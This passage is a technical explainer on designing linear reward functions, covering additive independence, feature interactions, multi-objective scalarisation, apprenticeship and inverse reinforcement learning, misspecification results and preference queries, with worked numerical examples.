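Both flips give an even chance of a fast trip and an even chance of a breakage, and differ only in which results occur together. If the value of a trip is a sum, u = f(minutes) + g(breakages), both flips have the same average value, so the owner should be indifferent between them. An owner who thinks a customer will forgive a late parcel or a broken item, but not both, will prefer the mixed flip, and no weighted sum of minutes and breakages can represent that preference.

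The test also works in the other direction. Write u(x, y) for the value of an outcome, and let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels of the two features. If the person is indifferent between the two flips for every x and y, then:

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

Setting the value of the worst outcome to 0 gives:

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so the value is a sum. The same equation ruled out a reward for the coffee and tea round, where the two parts were steps in time instead of features.

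Decision analysts call this property additive independence. Peter Fishburn defined it through indifference between gambles in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), and observed that many procedures for rating people and products rely on it, often without stating it. A rubric that adds up points for separate criteria relies on it too. In *Utility Theory* (1968), Fishburn gave the general condition that a person must be indifferent between any two gambles if each level of each feature is as likely in one as in the other. If every combination of levels is possible, it is enough to test gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

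Fishburn called this a simplifying assumption and saw no common-sense argument for adopting it in every situation. His example was dinner on two successive nights. One gamble gives an even chance of steak both nights or lobster both nights. The other gives an even chance of steak then lobster or lobster then steak. The chance of steak on each night is the same in both gambles, but someone who likes variety will prefer the second.

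A designer can easily misapply the test by trying only the best and worst levels of each feature, since a feature with many levels could still interact with another in the middle of its range. It is also a mistake to assume that passing the test makes value linear in the raw measurements. Passing shows only that value is a sum of functions, one for each feature, and these functions may be curved. To use minutes without a curve, the person must also be indifferent between a certain 20 minutes and an even chance of 10 or 30, and likewise between any other gamble on time and its average.

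The third mistake is to ask only about guaranteed outcomes. Suppose two features each score 0 or 1 and a person values the square root of their total. This person ranks guaranteed outcomes in order of total score. But the mixed flip always gives a value of 1, while the matched flip gives 0 or 1.41, an average of 0.71. Training maximises an average, so the designer also needs to ask about gambles.

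### Wanting more of everything is not enough

People often treat features as additive because more of each is always better. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, show why this doesn't follow. Their example assigns these values to combinations of health and wealth:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

This person always prefers a better chance of health, whatever their wealth, and a better chance of wealth, whatever their health. The features therefore satisfy utility independence, a weaker condition which requires that preferences between gambles on one feature do not depend on the level of the other. But they fail the coin-flip test, because an even chance of having both or neither is worth 2.5 on average, while an even chance of having health alone or wealth alone is worth 1.5.

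Writing h and w as 1 when the person is healthy or wealthy and 0 otherwise, the values fit the formula:

u = 2h + w + 2hw

The last term is an interaction. Wealth adds 1 for someone who is ill and 3 for someone who is healthy, so its weight of 1 shows only what it adds for someone who is ill.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, explains how to handle such cases. If two features are each utility independent of the other, their joint value has either an additive or a multiplicative form, and the multiplicative form includes an interaction. To tell which applies, the designer sets the value of having both features at their worst to 0 and both at their best to 1, then finds the value of improving each feature alone from worst to best. In the health example, these values are 0.4 and 0.2. Their total is only 0.6, so improving both features is worth more than the sum of the separate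 improvements. A total of 1 would mean the features can be added up, and a total above 1 would mean that each is worth less when the person already has the other.

With three or more features, Keeney's conditions still involve trade-offs between only two features at a time, or gambles on one. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) proves that if values are known to have either the multiplicative form or its additive special case, two trade-off judgements are enough to tell which, however many features there are. These judgements can replace the coin flips, which some people find hard to assess.

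People without technical training can answer such questions. Keeney assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two features were the percentage of requested blood that was unavailable and the percentage that expired unused. He confirmed that they were utility independent and obtained what appeared to be a reasonably good model of her preferences. He also describes a study by Yntema and Klem, in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem used a more general form that allowed for interactions, compared its predictions with each pilot's choices in 40 pairs of landings, and considered the results satisfactory. These cases show that people can describe interactions, although neither involved training an agent on the result.

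### Soup, and the product that repairs it

Suppose a robot delivers soup, and the delivery is worth 1 if the soup arrives hot and unspilled and 0 otherwise. Let h be 1 if it is hot and s be 1 if it is unspilled. A weighted sum with a constant c would have to satisfy:

Cold and spilled: c = 0

Hot and spilled: w₁ + c = 0

Cold and unspilled: w₂ + c = 0

Hot and unspilled: w₁ + w₂ + c = 1

The first three equations make c, w₁ and w₂ all 0, so the fourth cannot hold. The coin-flip test gives the same result, because the matched flip is worth 0.5 on average and the mixed flip is worth 0. The soup example even fails the weaker test of utility independence, since heat matters when the soup is in the bowl but not when it is on the floor.

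The designer can solve the problem by adding a third feature, the product h × s, with a weight of 1 and setting the other two weights to 0. The reward is then a weighted sum of features again. Whether an objective is linear therefore depends on which features are in the list.

Someone still has to decide which products of features to add. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairwise products. Adding the features themselves and the products of every larger combination brings the total to 1,048,575 terms, which can represent any reward on those features but are far too many to assign weights to.

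Interactions are often confined to small groups, however. Heat and spillage interact, but the value of arriving five minutes earlier might not depend on either. Bacchus and Grove draw a graph with a line between features that may interact, and show how to read from it which groups need a joint function. For six features with five levels each, a full table has 15,625 entries. If the features interact only within three separate pairs, three tables of 25 entries are enough. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) studies sums over groups that may overlap. It proves that when each group has at most two features, a value that never falls as any feature improves can be split into terms that never fall either, so each table can be held to the same rule.

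The extreme version of this repair, which Abbeel and Ng mention, is to use one feature for every pair of state and action. Their own experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four possible moves, which would need 65,536 features. They divided the grid into 64 blocks instead and gave each block one feature. They also proved how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a result close to an expert's. For a 95% guarantee, that number is about 1,900 times as large with 65,536 features as with 64. If each cell and move has a separate weight, learning about one cell also doesn't help with the cell beside it. A short list is useful because what is learned in one situation applies to others that share the same features.

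### What weights cannot select

Even when everyone agrees on the features, some reasonable policies can't be selected by any choice of weights that aren't negative. One example from the debate over scalar reward compares three policies by their scores on speed and care: (4, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Unless a weight is negative, the (4, 4) policy never has the highest weighted sum.

If the balanced policy had scored (6, 6), it would have scored highest under equal weights. On a chart of speed against care, (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line joining the two extreme policies, while (4, 4) lies short of it. Weights can be chosen to make a policy beyond that line score highest, but no choice of weights does this for a policy that falls short of it.

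A policy is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better on one feature without being worse on another. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the classical result that maximising a weighted sum always gives a Pareto-optimal policy if every weight is positive. The reverse isn't true, since (4, 4) is Pareto optimal among these three policies but no weights select it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which weighted sums find only two of the three Pareto-optimal decision rules.

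By contrast, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that linear weights can recover any Pareto-optimal result. The proof covers stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step and can choose actions at random. Randomness makes results between those of the individual policies achievable on average. Abbeel and Ng describe one way to add it, the earlier coin toss between two policies, where the agent tosses once at the start of each run and follows the chosen policy until the end. The average result, (5, 5), beats the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both counts. The balanced policy is therefore no longer Pareto optimal once mixtures are available, so the two results do not conflict.

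However, no weights make the mixture the only best choice. Only equal weights make (5, 5) a best choice, and they score both extreme policies just as highly, so training could return any of the three.

The mixture also still fails a company that needs every delivery to be tolerable, because each trip is either all speed or all care. A concave function, such as the square root, rewards balance, but the effect depends on whether the designer applies it before or after averaging over runs:

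| Policy | Average scores | Half of each average, added | Square roots of the averages, added | Square roots for each run, added and then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | 5 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Careful | (0, 10) | 5 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Taking square roots of the averages favours the coin toss. The balanced policy comes out ahead only in the last column, which scores each run before averaging. To train on that score, the designer usually has to include the running totals in the state, because the value of more speed depends on how much the trip has already accumulated.

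*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies functions of the averages, as in the fourth column. Such functions can express a preference for fairness between objectives, but earlier methods for optimising them needed many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper proves that a better method removes most of this gap. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, as in the ordinary case, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

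Another option, Tchebycheff scoring, ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the extreme policies fall short by 10 and the balanced one by 6, so the balanced one ranks first. If the designer applies this score to averages, the coin toss again ranks first, with a shortfall of 5.

The experimental evidence for Tchebycheff scoring is mixed. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that trade off several objectives, a smoothed version worked most reliably on problems with deep hollows. This version needs an ideal point, which is usually not known in advance, so the researchers estimated it and updated the estimate during training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that Tchebycheff scoring did better than linear weights in one experiment and worse in another.

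A designer can also maximise one feature subject to a minimum on another. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that one such method is algebraically the same as a weighted sum whose weights change during training. If care falls below the minimum, its weight goes up. The designer specifies the level of care instead of its weight, which is often easier. But a minimum on average care still allows individual trips with none, so a company that needs a guarantee for every trip has to apply the minimum to each one.

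### When to stay linear

Linear rewards have practical advantages that a designer loses by adding curves and interactions. People can inspect the weights and argue about them. Each answer to a question such as "which of these two trips is better?" rules out a simple region of possible weights, so fitting them is a convex problem, and a search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

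A linear reward also lets an agent reuse what it has learned when priorities change. To choose its next action this way, the agent needs what Barreto and colleagues call successor features, which are feature expectations that start from a particular action. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and has stored these totals for two policies it learned earlier:

| Next turn, then policy | Minutes | Breakages | Value at −5 per breakage | Value at −100 per breakage |
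|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then fast | 10 | 0.4 | −12 | −50 |
| Right, then fast | 14 | 0.1 | −14.5 | −24 |
| Left, then careful | 18 | 0.1 | −18.5 | −28 |
| Right, then careful | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

With minutes weighted at −1, the robot should turn left when a breakage is weighted at −5 and right when it is weighted at −100. It can work this out using only multiplication and addition. Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent that picks the best entry this way at every step does at least as well as any of its stored policies. The agent may still do worse than one trained for the new weights, because it can use only the policies it has stored.

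This also works for product features such as h × s, provided the agent recorded them while learning. The agent can't calculate the average of h × s from the separate averages of h and s, because soup that is hot on half of its trips and unspilled on half might be both on half of them or on none. A designer who might later care about an interaction should therefore have the agent record it from the start, even with a weight of zero.

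A weighted sum of features may be good enough when the objective is only approximately additive. Keeney notes that the additive and multiplicative forms can be good approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly. Abbeel and Ng prove that their method loses performance only in proportion to the largest error in the linear reward. But small errors can accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step can change the return by up to 1, the largest reward a single step can give in their setting.

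Abbas gives a case where the approximation fails badly. A weighted sum sets one exchange rate between two features, however much of each a person has. If the features are wealth and air to breathe, the sum implies that someone would sell their last breath for the same price as any other. The same sum might work well for people who always have plenty of air. A designer should therefore run the coin-flip test over the whole range of outcomes the agent could produce, because training may lead the agent to outcomes well outside the range people usually see.

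## Finding the weights of a linear reward

Once a designer has a list of features whose weighted sum is the reward, only the weights are left to find. People can help by doing the task while a program records what happens, or by saying which of two outcomes they prefer.

### Matching an expert's totals

Learning a task from an expert's demonstrations is called apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of things like collisions and time spent in each lane. Replaying the expert's exact movements would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

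A short calculation shows that coming close to these totals is enough. Write µE for the expert's feature expectations, µ(π) for the learner's, and w* for the true weights, which nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1. If ‖x‖ is the length of a vector x, the difference in value between the learner and the expert is:

|w* · µ(π) − w* · µE| = |w* · (µ(π) − µE)|

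≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖µ(π) − µE‖

≤ ‖µ(π) − µE‖

The second line holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The third line holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So if the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under every permitted set of weights, including the true one.

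To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

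In the max-margin version, step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves, which is to separate two groups of points by the widest gap. Here, one group contains only the expert, and the other contains the policies found so far. Solving this problem requires a quadratic program solver.

The projection version needs only arithmetic. It keeps one point, µ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. Each round, it draws a line from µ̄ to the newest policy's point and moves µ̄ to the point on that line nearest the expert's, µE. The next weights are the difference µE − µ̄, and t is its length. A weighted version of the earlier coin toss between policies can achieve any point on the line.

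When the algorithm stops, the collection contains at least one policy within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. The designer can look through the policies and pick one, or calculate a mixture that comes within ε of the expert's totals.

### The projection version by hand

Suppose there are two features. The expert's feature expectations are (2, 1), and those of the available policies are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The algorithm starts from (0, 0).

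| Round | Mixture µ̄ | Distance to the expert | Weights µE − µ̄ | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.45 | (0.4, 0.2) | (4, 0) |
| 4 | (1.9, 0.7) | 0.32 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0, 4) |

In round 1, the weights (2, 1) give the three policies scores of 0, 8 and 4, so (4, 0) wins. The point nearest the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0) is (2, 0). In round 2, the weights (0, 1) favour (0, 4). To find how far to move towards it, take the dot product of the weights with the step from µ̄ to the new policy, and divide by the squared length of that step:

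(0, 1) · (−2, 4) / (2² + 4²) = 4/20 = 0.2

Moving a fifth of the way from (2, 0) to (0, 4) gives (1.6, 0.8). The same calculation in round 3 gives a fraction of 0.8/6.4 = 0.125 and a new point of (1.9, 0.7).

That last point is a mixture that follows (0, 0) on 35% of runs, (4, 0) on 47.5% and (0, 4) on 17.5%. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the expert scores 1.5 and the mixture 1.3. The gap of 0.2 is within the guaranteed maximum of 0.32.

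The max-margin version would finish this example in its third round, once it has found all three policies. The expert's point lies inside the triangle they form, so no weights give the expert a higher score than all three, and t is 0. Following the three policies on 25%, 50% and 25% of runs matches the expert exactly. The projection version takes longer here because it keeps only the blended point and approaches the expert in a zigzag.

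Each set of weights in the table describes what the current mixture still lacks and isn't an estimate of what the expert wants. The first feature counts twice as much as the second in round 3, but only a third as much in round 4. No weights except zeros make this expert optimal, because at least one corner of the triangle always scores higher. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds, because it doesn't require recovering the expert's reward.

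### How much watching it takes

For k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". In practice the expert's totals are averages over a limited number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε (1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

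demonstrations. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 95% guarantee, coming within 10 units of the expert would take about 100,000 demonstrations, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

Their gridworld experiment needed far fewer. The agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, and 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Given the expert's exact totals, both versions approached the expert's performance at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

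Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared inverse reinforcement learning with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in cells that the demonstrations covered and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each block, using either the expert's most common move there or a random move drawn with the expert's frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while copying needed many more. The block rules never reached the expert's performance, because the best move can differ between cells of the same block. The comparison favoured inverse reinforcement learning in one respect, since the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features.

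The driving experiment used no true reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could use any of three lanes or the verge on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. Two other styles kept to the right and went off the road, one to avoid cars and the other to line up to hit them. The fifth stayed in the middle lane regardless of what was in it.

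| Style | Feature | Share of time, driver | Share of time, learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Collision | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Nice | Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 0.03 |
| Nasty | Collision | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Nasty | Middle lane | 46.7% | 32.0% | 0.05 |
| Middle lane | Middle lane | 100% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Middle lane | Left lane | 0% | 0% | −0.28 |
| Middle lane | Right lane | 0% | 0% | −0.51 |

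Abbeel and Ng chose one policy from each collection by eye and judged that it had the right style in all five cases. They also say the weights generally make intuitive sense, and the signs of the collision weights do. But the middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane, so the lane totals give no reason to think this driver disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left.

### Why the expert's reward stays unknown

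If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. Many less trivial rewards usually fit too. Suppose an experienced courier always takes a slow trip of 30 minutes with nothing broken over a fast trip of 15 minutes with one item broken. This shows that the courier considers breaking an item at least as bad as 15 extra minutes, but the exact figure could be 16 minutes or 16,000.

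*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified this ambiguity as a key difficulty and proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. This rule gives a definite answer, but the evidence doesn't favour that answer over other rewards that explain the same behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out. Demonstrations in a different setting can narrow the range. If the courier also accepts a breakage to save 40 minutes, the value of an item must lie between 15 and 40.

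#### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of behaviour can also have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which means that it spreads probability over the possible paths as evenly as the expert's totals allow. When actions have certain results, the probability of a path with feature totals f is

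P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where θ is the list of weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as likely. To fit the weights, the program calculates the totals the model predicts, subtracts them from the expert's and adjusts the weights in the direction of the difference. Like fitting weights to comparisons, this is a convex problem.

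If the three policies in the earlier example are three paths, the expert's totals of (2, 1) require probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula produces these when θ is (0.17, 0), which makes the path (4, 0) twice as likely as each of the others and gives the second feature no weight. Under this model, the runs that end at (0, 0) or (0, 4) are random departures from a preference for the first feature.

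A designer could easily misuse these weights by training an agent to maximise the reward they define. That agent would always choose (4, 0) and get none of the second feature. If only the second feature mattered, the agent would score 0 and the expert 1. The guarantee covers the random policy that matches the expert's totals, but not an agent that maximises the inferred reward.

Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to more than 100,000 miles of routes driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their starting points and destinations.

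| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice modelled one action at a time | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements are statistically significant but small. They show that the weights help predict where taxis go, but not that the weights match the drivers' real trade-offs.

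The paper also explains a problem that can arise when a model assigns probabilities one action at a time. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model that splits probability at each junction gives 50% to the third path and 25% to each of the two that share a road. These percentages can change for the return trip from B to A. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

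#### Playing against the worst weights

A learner that matches a mediocre expert ends up almost exactly as bad. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), avoid this by using the designer's knowledge, which is often available, of whether more of each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more is always better, which makes every weight zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1. They then set up a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner score worst compared with the expert.

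In the example with three policies, the learner's best choice is to follow the policy with totals (4, 0) on 62.5% of runs and the one with totals (0, 4) on the rest. This gives average totals of (2.5, 1.5), which beat the expert by 0.5 on each feature. The learner therefore scores 0.5 more than the expert under any weights the opponent could pick.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then moves weight from features on which that policy does well compared with the expert to features on which it does badly, and repeats. The final mixture gives each policy found along the way the same probability. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features. Syed and Schapire give k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Going from 64 features to 65,536 multiplies ln k by less than 3 and k ln k by about 2,700.

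Syed and Schapire also prove a tighter bound on how many demonstrations are enough. In the example where the earlier bound gave about 100,000, theirs gives about 14,000 if the other sources of error are negligible. They believe this part of their analysis also applies to the projection version, so the older algorithm probably needs fewer demonstrations than its own bound suggests.

The method can also run without an expert, by looking for the mixture with the best worst-case score. In the example this is an equal mixture of (4, 0) and (0, 4), with totals of (2, 2). The advantage over the expert depends on giving each feature the right sign. If the second feature were actually harmful, moving from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1.5) could lower the true reward. A designer who is unsure can enter each feature twice, once with each sign, but then the opponent can penalise any departure from the expert's totals,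 so the learner's best choice is again to match them.

### When people don't behave as the model assumes

To infer a reward from behaviour, a program needs a model of how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three common models:

- Optimality: the demonstrator always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions.
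- Maximum causal entropy: the demonstrator trades reward against keeping their actions random.

Any kind of departure from the optimality model can lead the program to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. With Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the designer needs the reward to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. Maximum causal entropy is more robust to error than the optimality model but less robust than Boltzmann rationality.

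None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, about as far as an unrelated reward.

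Their explanation uses a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping somewhere on the way. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Adding 99 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second changes the detour's value by

99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0

so the program can't tell the old reward from the new one. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the change is

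99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1

and the detour may become the better choice. With 9,900 and 10,000 in place of 99 and 100, the change is 100. A tiny error in the discount factor can therefore hide an arbitrarily large difference between two rewards.

A wrong belief about the world has a similar effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a grid that is either firm or slippery. On slippery ground, trying to go right moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on slippery ground, so a demonstrator there would act the same under either. On firm ground, where the agent always goes straight, going right scores 1 under the first reward but −1 under the second.

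These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. A short list of features may exclude such pairs. The detour example, for instance, only works if the features can reward one leg and penalise the other. In the 2023 paper, restricting rewards, for example to linear ones, leaves the results largely unchanged, though the negative results may disappear if the restriction removes every counterexample. Excluding the bad pairs this way only helps if the features can express the true reward.

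An empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Researchers have built models of people who dislike risk, or who discount the future more steeply at first than later. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder. A courier's record of slow trips, for example, could reflect either a preference for slow trips or a failure to find fast ones.

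A learner that only has to do what the expert did in the same setting can match the expert's feature totals without assuming that the expert was optimal. A designer who wants a reward to use elsewhere needs the weights themselves, and should be more cautious about inferring them from behaviour alone.

### Asking which of two outcomes is better

A demonstration only shows what someone chose from the options that happened to be available. With comparisons, the designer can decide which options to present. If a person prefers outcome A to outcome B, the weights must satisfy

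w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

where φ(A) and φ(B) are the feature totals of the two outcomes. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary, and the person's answer says which side to keep. After several answers, the remaining weights form a region with flat sides.

A good question removes a lot of this region whichever way the person answers. Shi and Knox describe an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues (2017), which generates pairs of trajectories, uses sampling to estimate how much of the region each question would remove, and produces a probability distribution over possible weights. Shi and Knox's own method calculates the cut directly, by finding a centre of the remaining region and asking a question whose boundary passes through it.

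With two features that are both good, the possible directions of the weights form a quarter circle. Let the features be time saved, in units of ten minutes, and the number of items kept intact. The direction then lies between 0 degrees, where only time matters, and 90 degrees, where only intact items matter. The tangent of the angle is the value of an item in units of ten minutes. Suppose a manager values an item at exactly 15 minutes, and each question is whether saving a certain number of minutes would justify breaking one more item.

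| Question | Minutes saved | Manager's answer | Remaining angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | No | 45° to 90° |
| 2 | 24.1 | Yes | 45° to 67.5° |
| 3 | 14.97 | No | 56.25° to 67.5° |
| 4 | 18.7 | Yes | 56.25° to 61.9° |
| 5 | 16.7 | Yes | 56.25° to 59.1° |
| 6 | 15.8 | Yes | 56.25° to 57.7° |
| 7 | 15.4 | Yes | 56.25° to 56.95° |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers leave 90/2⁷ = 0.7 degrees. The value of an item must be between 14.97 and 15.37 minutes. If the designer didn't know whether the features were good or bad, the weights could point anywhere in a full circle, and the designer would need two more questions to reach the same precision.

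With more features, the region no longer has an obvious midpoint, so Shi and Knox use either of two existing definitions of its centre. The analytic centre is a point well away from all the boundaries, and they expect it to be good enough for most short lists of features. Using the volumetric centre removes more of the region with each answer, so it is better when answers are hard to obtain. Both need O(n log κ) questions, with κ = nR/ε, where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the permitted error.

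If R is 1 and ε is 0.01, and we ignore the constant factor, n log₂ κ is about 100 questions for ten features and 220 for twenty. Making the permitted error ten times smaller adds only about 33 questions for ten features. Adding features increases the number more. Twenty features and all 190 of their pairwise products would take about 3,000 questions, which is a practical reason to include only the interactions that a test such as the coin flips has revealed.

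The program can choose its cuts this precisely because it invents the outcomes it asks about. It works out the difference in features that it needs, then makes up two trips that differ by that amount. Shi and Knox compare this to asking "would you rather" questions. They suggest rounding the numbers and moving the trips closer to ones that people know. Without these changes, a manager might have to choose between trips that no robot could make. The changes also make the questions easier to answer, but each moves the cut slightly away from the centre.

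### What inconsistent answers do

The bound on the number of questions assumes that every answer is correct. A wrong answer discards the part of the region that contains the true weights, and no later answer can bring it back.

Suppose the manager misreads the first question and answers yes, accepting a broken item to save 10 minutes. The remaining angles are 0 to 45 degrees. All the later questions offer less than 10 minutes, and the manager correctly says no to each. After seven questions the range is as narrow as before, but it puts the value of an item between 9.8 and 10 minutes instead of at 15. None of the answers contradict this, because the program never asks about an offer above 10 minutes.

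Mistakes on close choices do less harm. The third question offers the manager 14.97 minutes when the true value is 15, a difference few people could notice. If the manager mistakenly says yes, the final range is 14.6 to 14.97 minutes, which would be accurate enough for most purposes. People are probably more likely to make mistakes on close choices than on clear ones, so many of their errors will do little harm.

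Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that their method never repeats a question or collects conflicting answers. This saves questions but removes the most obvious way to notice a mistake. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 82%, but requires 21 questions. A long run of identical answers after one cut, like the manager's six refusals, is a warning sign that requires fewer questions. It suggests that the true weights may lie on the other side of that cut.

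Another remedy, used by Sadigh and colleagues, is to keep a probability for each possible set of weights. An answer that disagrees with a set of weights lowers its probability but doesn't rule it out. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer divides the probability of the weights that disagree with it by nine, relative to the weights that agree. Correct answers to later questions near the same boundary can then outweigh a wrong one. This method gives a range of plausible weights without a sharp cutoff, but the designer has to estimate the error rate.

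Repeating questions and using probabilities both work best when the errors are random. If the manager gives the same puzzling answers every time, the list of features may be incomplete. For example, the manager might accept a broken item to save 15 minutes on a morning delivery but refuse the same trade in the afternoon. The time of day may matter to them, and no weights on minutes and breakages alone can reproduce that preference.

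## What happens when a feature that matters is missing

Designers may leave out a feature such as the time of day because they forget it, can't measure it, or never imagined a situation where it would matter. The resulting loss can be negligible or enormous. Two theoretical results seem to contradict each other about how large the loss is, and comparing them shows what its size depends on.

### When the loss stays small

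Abbeel and Ng describe an incomplete list of features by adding a residual ε(s), which stands for whatever part of the true reward the features fail to capture in state s:

R*(s) = w* · φ(s) + ε(s)

Write ‖ε‖∞ for the largest size, positive or negative, that the residual reaches in any state. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm, which matches an expert's feature totals, then does worse than the expert by at most O(‖ε‖∞). The O hides a constant factor, which takes a few lines to work out. The true value of a policy is now:

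V(π) = w* · µ(π) + E[ Σ γ^t ε(s_t) ]

The second term can't be larger than ‖ε‖∞ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ). The learner already matches the expert on the first term, to within whatever tolerance the designer chose. On the second term, the worst case is that the residual helps the expert by the full ‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ) and hurts the learner by the same amount. The extra loss is therefore at most:

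2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

With a residual of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, where the highest possible return is 100.

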